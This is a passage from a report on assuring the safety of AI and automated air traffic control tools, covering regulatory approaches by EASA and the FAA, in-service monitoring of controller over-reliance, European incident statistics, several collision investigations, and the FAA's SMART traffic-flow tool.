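A controller who is busy, or who remembers how the old version worked, may speak to the pilot without using the function first. The hazard tables have no separate entry for this mistake, and the team decided that the exercise needed no causal analysis because nothing external could make the tools fail. An assessor could test for this mistake by giving controllers a blocked climb after several hours of ordinary traffic and recording how many use the function before they speak to the pilot.

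#### Gaps in the file

The logs for safety issues and operational limitations are empty, and the text still contains an instruction to fill in scenarios. The team did no safety work on the detailed technical design because it did not receive enough technical information.

Two exercises, at an earlier stage of development than the rest, used flight-path predictions sent by the aircraft. The team calculated that these messages would take at least 30 seconds on average to arrive. A jet at 450 knots flies nearly four nautical miles in 30 seconds. The exercises used simulated data without this delay, and the team set no requirement for it.

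There are good reasons for some of the gaps. The team assessed only the change, because earlier SESAR projects had covered the basic tools. The project also produced a separate human performance report, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 10.02a SPR/INTEROP-OSED for V3* (2019), where evidence on controllers' behaviour would normally appear. But the safety argument depends on manual checking, so the log should at least cite the evidence for it. An authority reviewing such a file should ask for a test result to support each statement that the controller will catch the tool's mistakes.

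### EASA's proposals for AI

EASA is preparing additional rules for tools that use AI, including machine learning, and summarised them in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026). The agency divides AI systems into levels according to how they relate to the user. Level 1 systems, such as a go-around predictor, help people obtain information, analyse it or make decisions. Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight.

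In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on the third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds more techniques and more advanced automation. In September 2026, the agency still described both the specifications and the new issue as proposals, so a provider seeking approval in late 2026 should use them as a guide to what the authority may ask.

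Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. A provider could address this with training and a clear display. The article does not require anyone to measure whether people rely on the system too much.

EASA goes somewhat further. It warns that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, what validation evidence they have, and how they will detect misuse and declining performance in service. These questions give an authority good grounds to request a test with unannounced failures, but they don't make one compulsory. They also don't cover skill loss.

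EASA proposes that AI tools that approved organisations use in their work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the output. Controllers can't verify a warning that never appears, and a controller who takes the absence of a warning to mean that there is no problem is not checking independently. A provider that wants to argue that its controllers verify the tool's output should have to show that they do before it gets credit for the verification.

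### The FAA's approach

The FAA both runs air traffic control in the United States and regulates aviation. Its air traffic organisation assesses changes under a safety management system with five steps: describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it. A panel of specialists usually rates how severe and how likely each outcome is. The organisation must reduce any high risk before making the change, and a separate FAA office oversees its work.

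A panel can list over-reliance or skill loss as a cause of a hazard and ask for a simulation, but the general process doesn't require a particular test for over-reliance, skill loss or changes in attention. The panel can therefore rate the risk as low on its own judgement that controllers will keep checking, without any evidence from controllers who have used the tool.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn, and recommends introducing AI step by step. A go-around predictor trained on past flights and then frozen would belong to the first group. The roadmap sets out how to develop assurance methods but does not list tests that a tool must pass. A US assessor therefore has to get tests for over-reliance, attention and skill loss into the individual tool's safety plan, preferably before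 the panel rates the risks.

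## Watching the barrier once the tool is in service

Before approval, a provider can test only what shows up in simulations and trials. Over-reliance can grow over months in which the tool seldom fails, and controllers may take a year or more to lose a skill. Routes and traffic also change, and the developer updates the software. The comparison that justified approval may no longer hold two years later, so the provider has to keep repeating it with live traffic.

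Accidents are too rare to provide that comparison. In 2024 Europe had more than 7.7 million flights, and EASA's *Annual Safety Review (ASR) 2025* (2025) lists three fatal accidents in European commercial air transport from all causes. ICAO counts 25 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in its European region in 2025, one of them fatal. Collisions account for a small part of this risk, and a tool could double that part without the increase being visible in the accident figures for many years.

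Even serious incidents are rare at a single provider. The Belgian provider skeyes had none in 2025 in categories A and B, the most severe on the European scale of A to E. Suppose a larger provider averages four A or B incidents a year and a new tool raises this to six. The provider would need about 20 years of records from before the change and 20 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If it counted all losses of separation and had 100 a year, it would have the same chance of detecting a 50% rise with about nine months of records on each side.

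### What to record

Less serious events are useful only if they have the same causes as the serious ones, so the provider should record how each event developed as well as the number of events.

| What to record | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Losses of separation, per flight and per hour | More missed conflicts, more traffic, or better detection of losses |
| The barrier that stopped each incident | Controllers notice conflicts later, or safety nets do more of the work |
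| Time from an alert to the controller's instruction | Doubt about the tool, a heavier workload, or a conflict the controller had already planned for |
| Alerts that controllers override | More false alarms, or a habit of dismissing true ones |
| Conflicts the tool missed, and who or what found them | Over-reliance or skill loss |

The last row is the most important because it gives the controller's miss rate when the tool flags nothing, which small simulations can't measure precisely. Analysts can find conflicts with DSNA's method of deleting instructions from recorded traffic, then check which ones the tool failed to flag. For those, they look at whether the controller, a colleague, a pilot or a safety net acted first.

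Suppose the tool misses 100 conflicts a month across a large centre. At first, controllers find 98 of them and short-term conflict alert finds the other two. A year later, controllers find 94 and the alert finds six. One month's figures could differ this much by chance, but three months of similar figures probably would not. The number of losses of separation might not have changed, because the alert caught the extra cases in time.

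Analysts should also record how much time remained when the controller acted. If controllers used to resolve unflagged conflicts six minutes ahead and now do so four minutes ahead, the barrier has less margin even though they still find every conflict.

Overridden alerts are harder to interpret. A controller may be right to override many alerts if the tool is poor, and one who never overrides any may have stopped judging them. Analysts can replay a random sample of overridden alerts and count how many were true.

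Some of this information has to come from controllers, who will report their own mistakes only if they expect fair treatment. skeyes says adopting "Just Culture", a policy of not punishing honest mistakes, made incident reporting easier. Automatic logs can fill some of the gaps. Each record should also include the software version, the number of controllers on the sector and whether the tool was working.

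The provider should decide in advance which results will lead to action. In the earlier illustration, the tool weakens the barrier once controllers miss about 18% of the conflicts it doesn't flag. A provider could investigate at 5% and reduce traffic or withdraw the tool at 10%. After each software update, the provider should rerun the tool on recorded traffic and recalculate these limits.

### Where serious incidents stopped in Europe

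EUROCONTROL reviews serious incidents each year with its Safety Function Maps, the barrier diagrams described earlier. EUROCONTROL's *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities* covers 254 incidents from 2023, reported by 26 providers. The next edition, by Blajev (2025), in *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities*, covers 291 incidents from 2024 and 33 providers. These are the figures for losses of separation in the air, including cases where an incident ended at a barrier without anyone having to act:

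| Where the incident stopped | En route, 2023 | En route, 2024 | Around airports, 2023 | Around airports, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict prevention | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Separation assurance by controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance by controllers | 56 | 31 | 67 | 100 |
| Airborne collision avoidance system | 28 | 44 | 23 | 27 |
| Pilots seeing the other aircraft | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
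| Chance | 9 | 18 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 98 | 97 | 101 | 147 |

In 2023, controllers' last barrier or an earlier one stopped 40 of 55 runway incidents. Pilots or drivers avoided the collision in another 12, and the outcome of the remaining three depended on chance. In 2024, the corresponding figures were 38, 8 and 1 out of 47 incidents.

The share of en-route incidents that got past every controller barrier rose from 43% to 64%. Different providers took part in the two years, so the rise doesn't prove that controllers became worse at their work. The sample also includes only incidents that had already become serious, not the thousands of conflicts that controllers resolve early, so separation assurance seems to fail every time.

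This selection can make a good tool look harmful. Suppose a provider has 100 serious incidents, of which controllers stop 60 at the last moment and 40 get past them. A new tool prevents 40 of the first group and five of the second. The share that gets past controllers rises from 40% to 64%, even though the number falls from 40 to 35. An assessor should therefore compare the number of incidents in each group per flight hour, not their shares.

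A conflict-detection tool also can't help prevent some of the incidents. Nine of the 11 incidents around airports in 2024 that only chance stopped involved drones. The drones had no transponders, so neither the controllers nor the airborne system could detect them.

The incidents that matter most for predictive tools are those EUROCONTROL calls "blind spots", in which a controller clears one aircraft and overlooks another nearby. They accounted for 39 of the en-route incidents in 2023 and 50 in 2024. In 28 of the 50, all the controller barriers failed. In 27 of the 50, the controller was giving an instruction to meet a standard exit level or the level in the flight plan, and in another 17, a pilot had asked to climb or descend. In 34 of the 50, the two aircraft had been only 1,000 feet apart vertically. A tool that checks a new level before the controller assigns it should help in these situations.

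The maps do not record whether such a tool was available, switched on or silent. A provider using the method to monitor a tool has to add this information to each case. Blajev also acknowledges that investigators often lack the information to rate every barrier.

In 17 of the en-route incidents in 2024, the display showed an aircraft in the muted colour used for flights that do not concern the sector. All 17 were blind-spot incidents, and 11 of them got past every controller barrier, compared with 17 of the other 33 blind-spot incidents. That difference could be due to chance, and it is unclear how much of the normal traffic appears in this colour. The figures are still a good reason to record the display settings whenever a tool dims flights.

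In 2024, controllers overlooked an aircraft in 15 incidents around airports. In ten of these, the controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft separated, and short-term conflict alert had helped the controller notice it in nine of those ten. If the number of conflicts noticed late with the alert's help rose after a predictive tool was introduced, that would be an early sign that the alert was detecting more of the conflicts controllers should notice themselves.

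Controllers also miss or disregard warnings about runways. In 2023, controller error led to 16 serious incidents in which an aircraft landed on an occupied runway or too close behind other traffic. EUROCONTROL reports that in five of them, the controller had a surface surveillance system available but did not use it or ignored its alert.

### What tools in long use have shown

The US conflict probe and Britain's iFACTS have been in daily use for many years, so they should provide the best evidence of what happens after approval. But their published results cover capacity and efficiency much more than missed conflicts.

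The 40% capacity gain that NATS reports for some iFACTS sectors implies that each aircraft now takes less of a controller's effort. Controllers may spend the saved effort on the additional aircraft, so their total workload may not have fallen. The capacity gain also does not measure how well controllers find the conflicts that iFACTS does not flag, and the British fieldwork described earlier could not measure such rare misses.

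Some controllers may hardly look at the second display where the US probe's alerts appear, so comparing centres before and after installation could mix controllers who relied on the probe with others who ignored it. Analysts could avoid this by examining radar tracks around individual alerts, as Wickens and colleagues did for conflict alert.

Simple before-and-after counts mislead when traffic changes. Suppose a sector has ten losses of separation a year before a tool arrives and ten a year afterwards, with 40% more traffic. The count is unchanged, but the rate per flight has fallen by 29% and the rate per pair of aircraft has roughly halved. Only the rate per pair suggests that controllers now miss a smaller share of conflicts, and only if conflicts rise in proportion to the number of pairs.

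Timing can also make a tool appear to help. A provider that averages four serious incidents a year may buy a tool after a year with eight. The next year will probably have about four, with or without the tool. Reporting changes can have the opposite effect. If the provider starts detecting losses of separation from radar data instead of relying on reports, the count will rise even if nothing else has changed.

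Providers also tend to introduce several changes at once. iFACTS replaced controllers' paper strips and gave them predictions, so either could cause a change in incidents. Staggering the introduction allows a fairer comparison, as it does for skill tests.

### When the warning and the controller fail together

Accident investigations cover few cases, but in much more detail. Unlike the incident counts, they can show why a warning and a controller failed at the same time.

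#### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. According to the 2004 report by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, one controller in Zurich was working two positions. Maintenance on the radar system had disabled the visual short-term conflict alert. The audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it.

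The controller had found the conflict himself by then. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision, and a few seconds later their airborne collision avoidance system told them to climb. They continued to descend, and so did the freighter's crew, following their own system's instruction. A controller in Karlsruhe had received an alert about two minutes before the collision. He tried repeatedly to phone Zurich but could not get through, because maintenance had also taken the main telephone system out of service.

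The visual alert, the second controller and the telephone were all unavailable that night, two of them because of the same maintenance work, though an analyst might have treated them as separate protections. A provider therefore needs to log which protections are unavailable at the same time, since separate availability figures for each would look good even if all three were sometimes unavailable together.

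#### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency.

In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Soper (2026) reports that the conflict alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. According to the agency's preliminary report, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. But he did not issue a safety alert, which would have warned the crews of the danger and, if possible, suggested another course of action. Soper concludes that a timely safety alert might have allowed one or both crews to avoid the collision.

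Wilson (2026), in a companion presentation with the same title, suggests why the alert had so little effect. Conflict alerts were common at this airport, and investigators were concerned that controllers had become desensitised to them. The alert also looked and sounded the same whether the conflict was mild or severe. The controller expected the helicopter crew to keep clear of the jet by eye, as crews regularly did there. He was also handling both helicopters and airliners.

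In the Wickens study, by contrast, facilities with more false alerts did not have slower responses. Both findings can be right. Controllers may tolerate many alerts when they can quickly see which ones matter, but that is harder at night, when they are busy and expect pilots to handle separation. One accident can't show how often desensitisation delays a response. The provider could find out by measuring response times separately for severe and mild conflicts, and for times when one controller covers two positions.

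Warning signs had appeared at the airport before the collision. Bedford, in *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, told senators that the problem was a failure to turn data into action, "not a lack of data". A monitoring programme can therefore have all the right indicators and still fail if nobody has to respond to them.

#### LaGuardia, 2026

On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. The NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026) reports that both pilots died and 39 people went to hospital.

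The controller cleared the truck to cross when the jet was just over 100 feet above the ground. He told the truck to stop nine seconds before the collision, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The airport's surface detection system gave no alert. The truck had no transponder, and the NTSB's chair said vehicles "merging and unmerging" near the runway had kept the system from establishing a reliable track, according to AVweb's *NTSB* (2026).

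Red runway entrance lights, which work independently of the controller's clearance, were on until about three seconds before the collision. According to the preliminary report, the system is designed to turn them off two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing point (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The lights therefore seem to have warned the truck correctly, while the tower received no warning.

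The controller was covering both the ground and the runway frequency because of another emergency, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*. The same emergency had probably brought the rescue vehicles together near the runway. If so, it made both the controller and the system more likely to miss the conflict. Testing the surface system with one vehicle far from any others, and the controller on a normal night, would not have revealed this combined effect.

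The case resembles the path that SafeOPS traced from a false go-around prediction to a vehicle on the runway, although no prediction was involved here. It also shows why the record should include the time of detection. The controller found the conflict too late, but a simple count would still list it as one that the system missed and he found.

These accidents are a biased sample, because investigators look hardest at cases in which everything failed. In a close call at Reagan airport, a surface alarm prompted controllers to cancel an airliner's take-off while another aircraft was landing, according to AVweb's *NTSB Preliminary Report Details Close Call Between American Airlines And King Air*. Controllers also told the landing aircraft to go around, but its crew said they had already landed. A provider that wants to know how often alerts help has to record cases like this one as carefully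 as the failures.

### SMART, a flow tool in national use

The FAA's SMART system (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) shows how hard it can be to judge a tool from outside. It forecasts congestion from about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. In June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract for SMART and a platform to replace the agency's ageing traffic-flow system. Limited operations began around Washington's three main airports on 21 September. On 10 November, the FAA announced that it had extended the tool to all 22 en-route centres.

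SMART produces forecasts and does not instruct aircraft. According to AVweb, FAA specialists in Washington review the forecasts and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The centre forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the head of Air Space Intelligence says the tool is for traffic managers and compares it to seeing four or five moves ahead in chess.

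#### The case for SMART and the objections

The FAA justifies SMART mainly as a way to improve efficiency. It expects less waiting on the ground and in the air, fewer diversions and better use of the airspace around storms. FedScoop reports that the tool is not meant to improve safety. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* explains that the FAA does expect it to help indirectly, because more predictable traffic will ease the pressure on controllers and let them concentrate on safety. The agency said that by 10 November SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

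The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and therefore could not speak to the tool's effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. This means the union did not help examine how changes in traffic flow might affect its members' work, though it is not evidence that the tool is unsafe.

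In October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool, writing that they had not seen any safety evaluation or testing reports (Shepardson, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace. The lawmakers also wrote that some frontline workers had learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all (FedScoop, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*).

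According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, a second group asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's risk assessments. The group also asked whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety and reliability and had a process for continuous monitoring. These are the right questions to ask about a tool already in service.

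Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* reports that, according to officials, phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the national expansion, and a dedicated centre reviews recommendations around the clock. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive proof of validation. They set a deadline of 30 November for receiving the validation data and the plans for handling an outage. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that the FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. No safety assessment of SMART appears to be public.

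The letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The timing alone is no reason to doubt the FAA's explanation.

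The 180 reroutes can't show whether SMART affects safety. If, to use an invented figure, one flight in 10,000 were normally involved in a loss of separation, we would expect 0.018 such flights among 180. Even if rerouting made a loss of separation ten times as likely, there would probably be none. The savings also leave out what happened in the sectors that received the rerouted flights.

The rapid expansion made a fair comparison harder. Lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, but the tool went national 50 days after launch. That left no en-route centre without the tool for comparison. The FAA can still compare centres by how many suggestions they accept, but those that accept more may also differ in weather, staffing and traffic.

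#### How a flow tool reaches the controller

SMART can strengthen or weaken the controller as a barrier even if it never appears on a controller's display, because it affects how many aircraft arrive and when. Traffic flow was poor at Reagan airport before the 2025 collision. Soper reports that the limit was 67 scheduled flights an hour, but airlines bunched their flights and the airport sometimes handled 80 or more. If conflicts rise in proportion to the number of pairs of aircraft, an hour with 80 flights has about 43% more conflicts than an hour with 67.

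The tower's controllers also routinely received arrivals closer together than they had asked for, which added to their workload. The FAA had installed a traffic metering system but had not activated it for this airport. The NTSB expects that system to provide steadier spacing, and a good forecasting tool could likewise help spread out a peak before it reaches the tower.

Better forecasts create a risk when managers use them to plan closer to the limit. Suppose a sector can safely take 100 aircraft in a given period, and forecasts are typically wrong by ten. Managers who plan for 80 have about a 2% chance of exceeding the limit. If a new tool halves the typical error to five, they can plan for 90 with the same chance of an overload. But controllers then handle 12.5% more aircraft in an ordinary period, and the number of pairs of aircraft rises by about 27%. If the typical error returns to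 ten on a stormy day, the chance of an overload is about 16%.

Human review protects against this only if the reviewers can recognise a bad forecast. They face the same temptation to stop checking that a controller faces with a reliable conflict-detection tool. Local managers may also see the benefit to their own facility more clearly than the extra traffic in a neighbouring sector.

The FAA could monitor these effects by recording the forecast and actual number of aircraft in each sector, how long each sector was over its limit, and the spacing controllers asked for and received. It should also record which suggestions each facility rejected and why. Analysts could then compare losses of separation and late resolutions in sectors that received rerouted flights with those in similar sectors that did not. If more conflicts reach the last barriers in the receiving sectors, the FAA should weigh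 that increase against the delays the tool has prevented.
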